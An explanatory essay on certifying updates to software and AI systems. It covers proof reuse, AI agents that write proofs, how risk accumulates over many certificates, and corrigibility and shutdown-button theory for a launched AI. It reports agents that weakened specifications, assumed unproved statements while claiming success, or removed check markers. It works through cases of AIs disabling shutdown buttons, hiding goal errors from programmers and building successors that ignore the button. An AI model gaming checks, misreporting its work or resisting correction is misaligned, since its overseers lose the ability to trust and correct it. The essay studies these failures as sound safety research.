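Checking a stored proof again also takes time. A full check of the xv6 proofs takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. To avoid repeating all of it, Kaashoek and Zeldovich built a tool that saves the checker's state and restarts from the first line that changed. In her thesis for ARIA's programme, Ammann sets a more ambitious goal of building a database that accepts a theorem only with its proof and can add new facts without rechecking everything else.

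### Updates to neural networks

Modular proofs work because most edits to a program are local. An update to a neural network usually changes weights in many layers, so the developers may have no unchanged part whose proof they can keep. They can still use the old proof as a guide to finding the new one.

Many of the networks that researchers verify consist of neurons that add up their weighted inputs and pass on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A verifier first tries to bound the network's output for all the inputs in question at once. If the bound is too loose, it picks a neuron, treats "positive" and "zero" as separate cases, and tries again in each. With n neurons there could be 2ⁿ cases, so the verifier's choice of which neurons to split on greatly affects how much work it must do. The finished proof is a tree of cases that the verifier has settled.

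Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built IVAN, a tool that reuses this tree to verify the updated network. In their worked example, verifying the new network takes nine bounding steps from scratch and five when starting from the old tree's final cases. Removing splits that had helped little the first time reduces the number to three.

They tested IVAN mainly on updates that round a network's weights to 16 or 8 bits so that it runs faster. Verification was on average 2.4 times faster for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for ACAS-XU, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. In the best case, it took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5. The networks had between 300 and 9,508 neurons.

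Larger updates reduced the benefit. When Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by 2 per cent, IVAN was still faster than starting again on all five image classifiers. At 10 per cent it was slower on four of them, because the splits from the old tree no longer worked well. Poor splits slow IVAN down but don't make its result wrong, since it still has to check every case for the new network.

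For updates that affect only the last layer, Ugare and colleagues prove that the old tree is certain to be enough if:

> size of the weight change ≤ m / (c × η)

Here m is the margin by which the old proof succeeded, c is the size of the vector that defines the property, and η is the largest output that the previous layer can produce. As with the tank, a proof with a wider margin still holds after a larger change.

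How large a network anyone can verify depends on the property being proved. In Ugare and colleagues' tests, the claims about ACAS-XU cover whole ranges of flight situations, but each of those networks has only 300 neurons. The claims about larger networks concern *local robustness*, which must be proved separately for each picture and means that no small change to the picture alters the label the network gives it. For one classifier, "small" meant changing each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255.

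Tools have improved since then, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. One of its benchmarks is named after VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, though the tools can't necessarily settle every question about a network included in the competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. The competition's properties concern only a network's inputs and outputs, not outcomes in the world. Large language models are harder still to verify, because they are much larger and nobody has formally defined most of the properties that people want them to have.

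The competition also showed that a change to the software that runs a network can be an important update, though it is easy to miss. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues found that a result very close to the boundary of a property can change with the software, even if the weights stay the same. They therefore fixed the software version and the hardware when they checked counterexamples. A developer who replaces either may have a different system, so a careful certificate would name both.

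### How far AI has reduced the cost

Until recently, people wrote most proofs about software by hand. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software more to this manual work than to any limit of the theory. Benchmarks show that AI models are rapidly getting better at it. DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore missing proof hints in a program, which is similar to repairing a proof after an update. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best result in the original DafnyBench study was about 68 per cent. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the best single model solved 89 per cent of 782 tasks, and the models together solved 97 per cent.

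Whole projects are harder because their parts depend on each other. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 43 software projects and 90 minutes for each. The agents had to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, met 87 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. On the harder projects, agents sometimes rewrote a piece of code and broke proofs elsewhere. Stronger models have come out since. Ye and colleagues left maintenance for future work, so their figures are better evidence of how hard it is to prove a project the first time than of how hard it is to prove it again after later updates.

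The xv6 project has the most direct evidence about updates. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the kernel's 6,657 lines in 102 days, using less than $3,000 of AI subscriptions plus some rented computers. The comparison with seL4's $3 million is only rough, because the xv6 figure leaves out the time of two operating systems experts, who wrote more than 6,000 prompts. Their theorem also doesn't show that one process can't leak data to another, but it covers several processors running at once and much more of the hardware than seL4's does.

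They verified the compiled program, so almost any edit moved the addresses of functions and upset many proofs. During the project they updated the proofs to a new version of the code 26 times, and could measure 25 of those updates:

| Change | Agent time to repair the proofs |
|---|---|
| Typical (median) update to the code | 35 minutes |
| Quickest update to the code | 2 minutes |
| Slowest update to the code, which also changed a specification | 12.2 hours |
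| Three updates to the hardware model | 0.8, 1.7 and 10.9 hours |

The 25 updates together used 1.8 per cent of the project's agent time. Most were mechanical, so they can't be compared directly with the year the seL4 team spent on reply capabilities. Still, as in the tank example, updating the proof usually takes little work when only the code changes, but can take a lot when the specification or the world model changes.

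Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports that producing verified security software with AI agents took 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable work by hand would need. This figure comes mainly from one encryption module, which took about six hours of human supervision. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable version. The proof shows that the module won't crash or read memory it shouldn't, but not that it computes the right answer.

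### What people still have to check

Dalrymple and colleagues predicted savings of this kind in 2024. They argued that a developer who relies on thorough testing must repeat it for each new AI system, but that once researchers have good specifications and scalable tools, they could likely verify new systems at "much lower marginal cost". The xv6 updates support this prediction for software whose specification stays the same.

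The remaining work is for people to audit the specifications and assumptions. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann expects trust to concentrate there. Suppose an update needs 40 hours of proof work and 10 hours of auditing. If AI cuts the proof work to one hour, the total falls from 50 hours to 11. Even if the proof work took no time, the auditing would still take 10 hours, so the update can't become more than five times faster unless auditing gets faster too.

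Auditing is much less work than reading the proofs. The xv6 development contains about 1.6 million lines, but to understand what its main theorem means, a reader needs only about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus some 21,000 lines of an existing processor model. If an update doesn't change these lines, the reader has nothing new to audit, and a computer can confirm that they are unchanged. Mandiga and Li did this in their experiment by comparing digital fingerprints of each specification before and after the rewrite.

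But short specifications can still be wrong. In Philipp's project, an agent writing a program for secure remote login swapped two items in the recipe for an encryption key. The program passed every proof because no specification covered the order. The mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with a standard program.

Correcting a world model can also mean repairing proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests that compared their model of the computer with three reference implementations, and found 35 discrepancies. In their model, for example, the disk handled requests in order, while the emulator they used could handle them in any order. They corrected the model and then had to repair the proofs about the disk driver.

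Another reason to audit is that AI agents sometimes make a proof easier by changing what it proves. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept specifications and proofs in the same file, agents would weaken a specification, sometimes until it guaranteed nothing. Philipp's agent made the checker assume statements that the agent couldn't prove, then reported success. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), which describes extending the proof about a memory-management program, warns that a silently weakened theorem can pass every check and certify the wrong property.

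The xv6 team came close to making such a mistake. Their theorem about recovering from a crash assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, so it proved nothing about data already on the disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but neither team member had read all of it. They found out only when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

Dalrymple and colleagues are probably right about updates that change only the code. Their claim is weaker for the AI systems they most want to certify. Developers usually release a new model because it can do something the old one couldn't, and people then use it in new places. This changes the use, the world model and often the specification, the parts that take a lot of work to redo.

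### Who checks the change

People who update a kernel or a tank controller judge the new version with a proof checker that isn't part of the system, and they can replace the checker too. After finishing their proofs in a checker called Rocq, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent translate everything into Lean, where the proofs were half as long and ran about five times faster. They didn't need a theorem showing that Lean can be trusted, because they could rely on their own judgement and Lean's record. The Löbian obstacle would prevent a self-modifying AI that acts only on formal proofs from justifying such a switch to an equally strong checker.

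Unlike a certificate, a pre-launch proof is meant to cover every later change to the system in advance. Changes to the surroundings mostly don't affect it, because it concerns only the AI's aims. But it doesn't allow for people changing their minds. An AI with goal stability keeps G, so people can't simply give it a new goal, as they would rewrite a specification. G itself would have to require the AI to take their changing wishes into account, as coherent extrapolated volition was supposed to do.

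Outside checks are slow by comparison. The million successive code changes that Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined would take about 66 years to verify at the xv6 project's median of 35 minutes. An AI could instead make many changes to a copy and submit only the final version, as long as it can't run the versions in between. It could also write the proof, as the agents did for xv6. People would have to keep control of the checker and the specification, since several of those agents altered the specification when a proof was difficult.

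## Does the risk add up over many certificates?

A system that stays in service for years may need hundreds of certificates, and each has some chance of being wrong. Yudkowsky raised the same worry in 2012 about an AI that rewrites itself many times. He argued that if each of a billion self-modifications has an independent chance of corrupting the AI's goals, they will almost certainly end up corrupted. Nobody checks the changes in his example, but the same arithmetic applies to a regulator who approves one certificate after another.

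### How small risks accumulate

Suppose each change has a probability ε of causing a fatal error, whatever happened before it. The first change is safe with probability 1 − ε, the first two are both safe with probability (1 − ε)², and all n are safe with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The probability of at least one fatal error is therefore:

> 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.0001 and there are 10,000 changes, this comes to about 63 per cent.

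| Chance of a fatal error at each change | After 100 changes | After 10,000 changes | After a billion changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | Practically certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | Practically certain |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% |

Failure isn't nearly certain over a billion changes if the chance at each is small enough, as the last row shows. Yudkowsky's claim that any independent chance would add up to about 1 is therefore not quite true. But developers could hardly establish such a small chance by testing, because by the rule of succession it would take about a trillion successful trials.

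The formula also assumes that nobody repairs an error. This is plausible for an AI's goals, since an AI with corrupted goals would use them to judge its next change. It is less plausible for a tank controller, because the people who inspect the next version still want the same thing.

Yudkowsky's remedy was formal proof, because a proof doesn't become less reliable as it gets longer. In a 2005 comment, quoted in Muehlhauser's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (MIRI, 2013), he added that this holds only if the axioms are consistent. A proof of goal stability would leave one opportunity for error instead of a billion, but the probability of that error could still be high.

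### Assumptions that can fail on any day

Dalrymple and colleagues use the same formula for errors in a world model. They note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The chance that an assumption fails can matter much more than the risk stated in the certificate. The warehouse robot's certificate allowed a one-in-a-million chance of a violation in thirty days, assuming that nobody runs in the aisles. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each day that somebody runs. The assumption holds for all thirty days with probability 0.999³⁰, or about 97 per cent. In the other 3 per cent of cases the certificate guarantees nothing, though most of those runners will never meet the robot. Over a year of renewals, the chance that somebody runs on at least one day rises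 to about 31 per cent. Renewing the certificate doesn't reduce this chance unless the firm uses what it learned in earlier months to correct the model or keep people from running.

Real failure rates may not be constant. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considered a model in which AI agents fail at a constant rate for each minute that a task would take a person. Under this model, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The model fitted the available data well, but in 2026 Ord concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

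*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that such data can't distinguish a falling failure rate within each task from differences between tasks. Data on certified systems could mislead a regulator in the same way. Suppose half of the systems have a 10 per cent chance of failing each month and the other half 0.1 per cent. The average failure rate is about 5 per cent in the first month. After two years it is below 1 per cent among the surviving systems, not because any of them has become safer but because most of the riskier ones have already failed.

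### One launch or a thousand deployments

The formula seems to favour the pre-launch proof, because people have to get it right only once. If the proof has a 5 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, the total risk is 5 per cent. Now suppose developers certify a thousand deployments, each with a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that leaves the system unsafe. They should expect about ten flaws, and the chance of having none is less than one in 20,000.

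But people can recover from many flaws in a limited deployment, for instance by withdrawing the system. If 99 per cent of the flaws are recoverable, the chance of an unrecoverable one is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, for each deployment. Over all thousand it is:

> 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

| Share of flaws that are recoverable | Chance of at least one unrecoverable flaw in 1,000 deployments |
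|---|---|
| 90% | 63% |
| 99% | 9.5% |
| 99.5% | 4.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% |

All of these inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. With these numbers, certification is riskier than the single proof if 99 per cent of flaws are recoverable, and safer if 99.9 per cent are. Someone who shares Karnofsky's view that even a carefully checked launch has a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe would prefer certification if at least about 77 per cent of flaws are recoverable.

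The calculation includes only unrecoverable flaws. About ten deployments would still go wrong in either case, and some might hurt people before anyone stopped them.

### One flaw in every certificate

The thousand deployments in this example fail independently, but real certificates may share a verifier, a world model or a library of proofs. Suppose all thousand rely on one verifier, and the only risk is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in it makes every certificate bad. The chance that at least one certificate is bad falls from nearly 100 per cent to 1 per cent, but if one is bad, all thousand are, so the expected number of bad certificates is still ten.

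Sharing a verifier therefore replaces the near certainty of a few failures with a small chance of widespread failure. This is better only if people could recover from the widespread failure. An operator can replace one faulty controller with a backup, but can't rely on the backup if the same faulty verifier certified it.

If s is the chance of an unrecoverable shared flaw, and u is the chance of an unrecoverable separate flaw in each deployment, the total risk is:

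> s + (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − u)ⁿ]

If s is 2 per cent and 99.9 per cent of the separate flaws are recoverable, the total risk for a thousand deployments is about 3 per cent. Raising the recoverable share to 99.99 per cent only reduces the total to about 2.1 per cent, because the risk from the shared flaw remains.

Widely used tools do contain such flaws. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a 1993 fault in Intel's Pentium chip that affected the arithmetic of three to five million processors, and a bug in a search routine in Java's standard libraries that programmers found only after nine years. The bug appears only when the routine searches a very large list, so years of good results on shorter lists did not reveal it.

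Two checks reduce the risk only to the extent that they fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining different sensors in a car, or different models that look for malicious inputs. If each check misses one dangerous system in a thousand, and their errors are independent, only one in a million will get past both. But if a tenth of each check's misses come from a mistake in a world model that they share, about one in 10,000 will get past both, a hundred times as many.

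### A budget for errors

Developers can keep the total risk of a long series of certificates below a fixed limit by allowing each new certificate a smaller chance of error than the last. This works because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the errors are independent.

For a total error budget δ, one suitable allowance for certificate number k is:

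> δ / [k(k + 1)]

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms cancel in the sum, and the first n allowances add up to δ × [1 − 1/(n + 1)]. This is less than δ however many certificates there are. With a budget of 1 per cent, the first certificate is allowed a one-in-200 chance of error, the hundredth about one in a million, and the thousandth about one in 100 million.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) use this schedule for the error budget of their self-improving program. To show why the program needs an error budget, they simulated 2,000 programs through 40 rounds of proposed changes. At one of the two accuracy settings tested, when programs kept every change that looked better in a quick screening, 76.5 per cent of them accepted at least one change that was no improvement.

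The smaller allowances are practical if the only source of error is chance variation in a sample. With the Hoeffding test, detecting the same improvement at the thousandth change takes only about 3.5 times as many trials as at the first, although the permitted error is 500,000 times smaller. But if developers think there is a one-in-200 chance that they have left something important out of a world model, running more trials inside the model won't reduce that chance to one in 100 million.

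The budget also leaves out shared flaws in the checking software. Wu and colleagues assume that the software that runs the tests and tracks the budget works correctly and that the program can't alter it. Anyone who changes that software needs a separate argument that the new version is valid.

A less strict kind of budget limits the proportion of accepted updates that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad update at all. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested this on AI agents that revise their own prompts, tools and workflows. When the agents kept every update with a higher test score, an average of 45.59 per cent of the accepted updates made them worse. With the budget, the figure was 2.78 per cent, and the agents' final scores were higher than with stricter statistical rules. Accepting a few bad updates in return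 for higher scores is worthwhile when people can undo them. But at that rate, a thousand accepted updates would include about 28 bad ones, which is far too many if even one could be irreversible.

### When every approval is correct

Quality can also decline without a single mistaken approval. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. A regulator may approve a new drug because it is at most slightly worse than an existing one, then approve another because it is at most slightly worse than the new one. After several rounds, the latest drug may be much worse than the original.

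Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) found in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that updates to medical software could cause the same problem. They studied rules for approving updates automatically, because the US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting companies update software under a procedure agreed in advance. They measured a diagnostic program by its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than 5 percentage points.

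In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one it lowered. Each update was acceptable by itself, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. A rule that compared each update only with the last approved version let through about nine on average over 200 rounds. Sensitivity fell from about 79 per cent to 72 per cent, so the final version would miss about 73 more of every 1,000 ill patients than the first.

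Comparing every update with the original version isn't enough either. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved on a weak original, then had periods of getting worse. Versions worse than the one in use kept passing because they were still better than the original. Sensitivity ended at 75 per cent, compared with 80 per cent under the rules that Feng and colleagues recommend. Those rules compare each update with both the latest approved version and earlier ones, and use an error budget. In the first simulation, they kept sensitivity at about 78 per cent.

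A certificate with a fixed specification limits this kind of decline. Every version of the tank controller has to keep the water within one metre of its target, no matter how the previous version performed. But a series of valid updates can still use up the safety margin, as the gentler controller did when its guaranteed range grew from half a metre to the full metre allowed.

Strict rules also delay improvements. When Feng and colleagues simulated updates that were all much better than the version in use, approving everything gave an average sensitivity of 79 per cent over the whole period, compared with 75 per cent under a budgeted rule. Over a longer time, the budget can become so small that almost nothing passes, a problem statisticians call "alpha-death". Feng and colleagues avoid this by counting only errors within a recent window and restoring the allowance used by older tests. This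 limits how often bad approvals happen but not how many accumulate over decades. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

Their guarantee also depends on patients and data staying much the same. In simulations where conditions changed often, bad updates sometimes looked better than the version in use and were approved. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) proposes approval rules meant to control errors while the data changes.

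### Why a proof can still be wrong

The calculations so far assume that the chance of a flawed proof is known. It is hard to estimate, but it is certainly not zero. Wei Dai had pointed out two problems in cryptography, bad definitions of security and wrong proofs, and Muehlhauser's MIRI article gives examples of both.

In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system efficiently could also factor large numbers efficiently, which mathematicians assume is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's formal definition of security had not covered that attack. In 2007 researchers published a digital signature scheme with a four-page proof of its security. The proof contained an error that nobody had noticed, and two years later others showed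 how to break the scheme.

Ord and colleagues show how to include this possibility in an estimate of risk. Let X be a catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then:

> P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report normally gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

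The same adjustment can be large for an ordinary certificate. If the warehouse robot's certificate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed certificate means a 10 per cent chance of a violation, the total risk is about one in 10,000, not the proven limit of one in a million. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would make almost no difference to the total.

Ord and colleagues apply this reasoning to particle colliders. A 1999 analysis estimated that one American collider had less than a two-in-a-billion chance each year of producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the accumulation formula gives about a 0.3 per cent chance that the argument was flawed. A machine-checked proof largely avoids this build-up of calculation errors, but it does not show that the world model is right.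 For example, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

The collider argument had a flaw. It relied partly on planets and stars having survived similar natural collisions, but the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published this objection when the collider had already been running for five years. After correcting for the flaw, they still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion a year.

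Mathematics has many similar cases, in which an argument is wrong but its conclusion is right. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects examples and finds that flawed proofs of true claims seem much more common than proofs of false ones. Olga Taussky-Todd, for example, spent three years correcting mistakes in David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, and there was only one paper she could not repair. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, but it suggests that P(X | not A) can be low when experts have good reasons to believe a claim before they prove it. It is less reassuring about advanced AI, because nobody has comparable experience of which designs are safe.

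An independent second argument reduces the risk, since both arguments would have to fail. Ord and colleagues give the example of a study of whether the Large Hadron Collider at CERN might create dangerous black holes. According to the study, any black holes would quickly decay. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and natural collisions would already have produced similar ones without harm. If they could lose their charge, the long lives of certain dense stars would still rule out black holes that grow fast enough to threaten the Earth.

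Developers could do the same for a pre-launch proof, but they would have to find all the arguments before launch. With repeated certification, they can add new ones later by having another team build a different world model or use a different verifier. This takes more work than reusing old proofs, but a developer who reuses a world model also carries over any mistake in it.

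## What if an error is found after a sovereign AI is launched?

People may discover a flaw in a pre-launch proof only after the AI is running, when they can no longer choose another design. Their options then depend partly on whether the AI has a reason to help them.

| Error | Example | Does an AI with goal stability have a reason to help fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | The designers told the AI to maximise smiles, but they cared about happiness | No, because after the change it would produce fewer smiles |
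| Wrong proof | A step in the theorem about successors is invalid | Yes, until a successor with a different goal takes over |
| False assumption | The theorem assumes that no other program can write to the AI's memory, but one can | Yes, until something overwrites the goal |
| Hardware fault | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the stored goal | Yes, if the AI finds the fault before it acts on the altered goal |

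An AI that tries to keep the right goal also tries to repair anything that threatens that goal. But once a bad proof or a faulty chip has changed the goal, the AI protects the new one just as reliably. If the designers chose the wrong goal, the AI protects that goal from the start.

### Why a stable goal preserves mistakes

Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep that goal, because the AI will achieve more of what it wants now if it still wants the same thing later. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies this argument to programmers who discover a mistake in an AI's goal. Suppose an AI has the goal U, but its programmers meant to give it V. As measured by U, the AI expects to achieve 100 units if they leave it alone and 5 if they replace U with V, so it would lose 95 units if they corrected it. The AI may understand that they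 meant V, but knowing this doesn't change its goal. Instead, it gives the AI a reason to hide the discrepancy from them.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an AI may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes. Staying in operation might serve one goal but damage the others, so Omohundro's argument needs further assumptions about what the AI values. This is a fair criticism of the argument as applied to AIs in general. It is less reassuring once people have found a mistake in an AI's goals, because they can't assume that the goal of respecting their wishes is correct.

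### How the early designs allowed for error

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky tried to design an AI that would want its programmers' corrections. The AI would treat its stated goals as its best current estimate of what the programmers meant, not as the final definition of what it should do, and it would treat anything they told it as evidence of what they meant.

Suppose the AI gives a 90 per cent chance to one reading of an instruction and 10 per cent to another. It acts on the first reading, and a programmer objects. If programmers who meant the first reading would object 2 per cent of the time, and those who meant the second would object 80 per cent of the time, the chance that they meant the second rises to:

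> (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 82 per cent

The AI was also supposed to examine where its own code came from, because a line that a programmer intended deserves more trust than one caused by a typing error. Yudkowsky hoped that an ideal AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was, and that it would redesign itself if a later researcher found a better theory of Friendliness. He admitted that this openness to new philosophical arguments might make the AI's morality more fragile.

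The weak point is the rule the AI uses to interpret the evidence. Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine an AI that is unsure what will give people the most "internal satisfaction". It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because its uncertainty doesn't extend to whether internal satisfaction is the right goal.

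Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposes that a young AI should stop rather than guess, and that a human "Last Judge" should look at what the AI is about to bring about and be able to veto it. Both measures work best before the AI has done much. The veto is also useful only if the judge can recognise a bad outcome from what the AI shows them.

### What a tripwire is for

By 2012 Yudkowsky regarded such checks as fallbacks that could not replace a sound design. A *tripwire* is code that stops an AI when it does something a sound design would never do. One of his examples would go off when the AI formed the aim of deceiving its programmers, before it started looking for a way to do it.

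A tripwire has to survive self-modification, so the AI must prefer being suspended and examined to carrying on with its plan. Yudkowsky called this a hard open problem. He also thought that developers would misuse the alarms by finding the fault, patching it and declaring the AI back on track. He believed an alarm usually means that the designers have misunderstood their own design and should abandon it.

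Patching a design after an alarm is risky because the patch may hide the flaw from the tripwire without removing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fifth of new designs are sound and a tripwire catches 90 per cent of the others. A new design that sets off no alarm is then sound with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 71 per cent. Suppose also that when a team patches a design that set off the alarm, one patch in ten removes the flaw, three in ten only hide it, and the rest leave the alarm sounding. A team that keeps patching until the alarm stops will end up with a sound design only 25 per cent of the time. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a similar failure when some of its agents removed the markers that the researchers' check relied on.

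Others in the 2012 discussion replied that several imperfect layers of protection are still better than one. That holds only if the layers fail independently, and Yudkowsky doubted they would against a much more capable AI.

### The shutdown problem

An AI is *corrigible* if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down. Soares and colleagues wanted an AI that had no wish to resist, because they thought it unwise to build one that wanted to resist and merely couldn't. They studied the simplest form of correction, a shutdown button, and asked for an AI that:

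- shuts down when someone presses the button;
- does not try to prevent anyone from pressing it;
- does not press it or cause anyone else to;
- builds successors and helpers only if they obey the button too;
- otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Suppose an AI runs a factory, U_N measures success at its normal goal, and U_S measures how well it shuts down. Scoring the AI by U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button and by U_S if somebody does can give it a reason to interfere with the button. Say that normal operation is worth 100 points, shutting down is worth 10, the chance of a press is 50 per cent, and the AI loses 5 points if it disables the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55 on average, and disabling it is worth 100 − 5 = 95, so the AI disables it. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 200, the AI scores higher when someone presses the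 button, and it may do something alarming to make sure they do.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way to remove both motives. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would try to take control of the explosives or the guard, unless it did not care whether they went off. Soares and colleagues achieve this indifference with a compensating term f:

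> U = U_N, if nobody presses the button
>
> U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does
>
> f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here, a is the AI's action before it learns whether anyone will press the button, and E is the average value it expects. In the factory, f is 100 − 10 = 90, so shutting down is now worth 10 + 90 = 100, the same as carrying on. Disabling the button would leave the AI with 95, so it has no reason to disable it. When someone does press the button, f is already fixed, and the AI can do well only by shutting down properly.

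The formula fails when the AI builds something. Suppose the factory needs new machines, and machines that stop when the button is pressed cost one unit more than machines that don't. Any that keep running after a shutdown do damage that counts as −1,000 on the shutdown scale.

| Machines | U_N if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | Compensation f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
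| Obey the button | 99 | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| Ignore the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The AI builds the machines that ignore the button. The compensation grows to cover any amount of damage, so the AI will not give up even one unit of utility to prevent that damage. Arbital's *Utility indifference* identifies the missing requirement that the AI should want to keep the button working even when it can modify itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) adds that an indifferent AI might dismantle its own button if it found a slightly better use for the parts.

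The AI may also try to "manage the news". Suppose it will receive 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But if it builds a small arm that presses its button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. E[U_N | no press] is then 10, and the compensation gives the AI 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm. By the same reasoning, a more powerful AI that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after any disappointing result, so that people would press the button.

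Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the problem of successors, because the compensation that makes the AI indifferent also makes it careless about what it builds. This is the more serious failure for a pre-launch proof, since the AI might lose the button the first time it rewrites itself.

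### The off-switch game

An AI might also keep its off switch because it learns something when a person uses the switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot with a plan whose value to a human is U. The robot wants to maximise U but doesn't know what U is. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

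Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that U is 10 and a 40 per cent chance of −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6, because the human allows the good plan and stops the bad one. With such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives.

But people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot should wait only if e is below 40 per cent. If it is 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, e has to be below 5 per cent. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the plan is more likely good than bad, the rule is:

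> wait if e < q, where q is the robot's own estimate of the chance that the plan is bad

The robot therefore defers only while it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general condition for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

> (|μ| / σ²) × P(correction) < average slope of the human's response

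P(correction) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The slope shows how much more readily the human allows a plan as its value rises. It is easier to get the robot to defer when it is very unsure and the human's choices closely track U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch when the human is fallible.

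Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give its passenger an off switch. A sovereign AI might come to see its operators as the car would see the toddler. Designers could make the AI less confident than the evidence warrants, but it would then do its job less well, and the loss grows with the number of options it has. The AI might also have another way to learn what people want, in which case it could disable the switch, find out, and then decide what to do.

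This makes the game less helpful after a launch than it first appears. It protects people from errors that the AI already considers possible. If the designers made a mistake in how the AI learns about human values, q may be close to zero when it should be large.

### Thornley's theorems and proposal

Three theorems in *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) show that similar failures occur in a much wider class of agents than these formulas cover. Under conditions that look harmless, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, and an agent that prefers to shut down will try to make them press it. One condition is that the agent cares about outcomes and has no separate dislike of interfering with the button.

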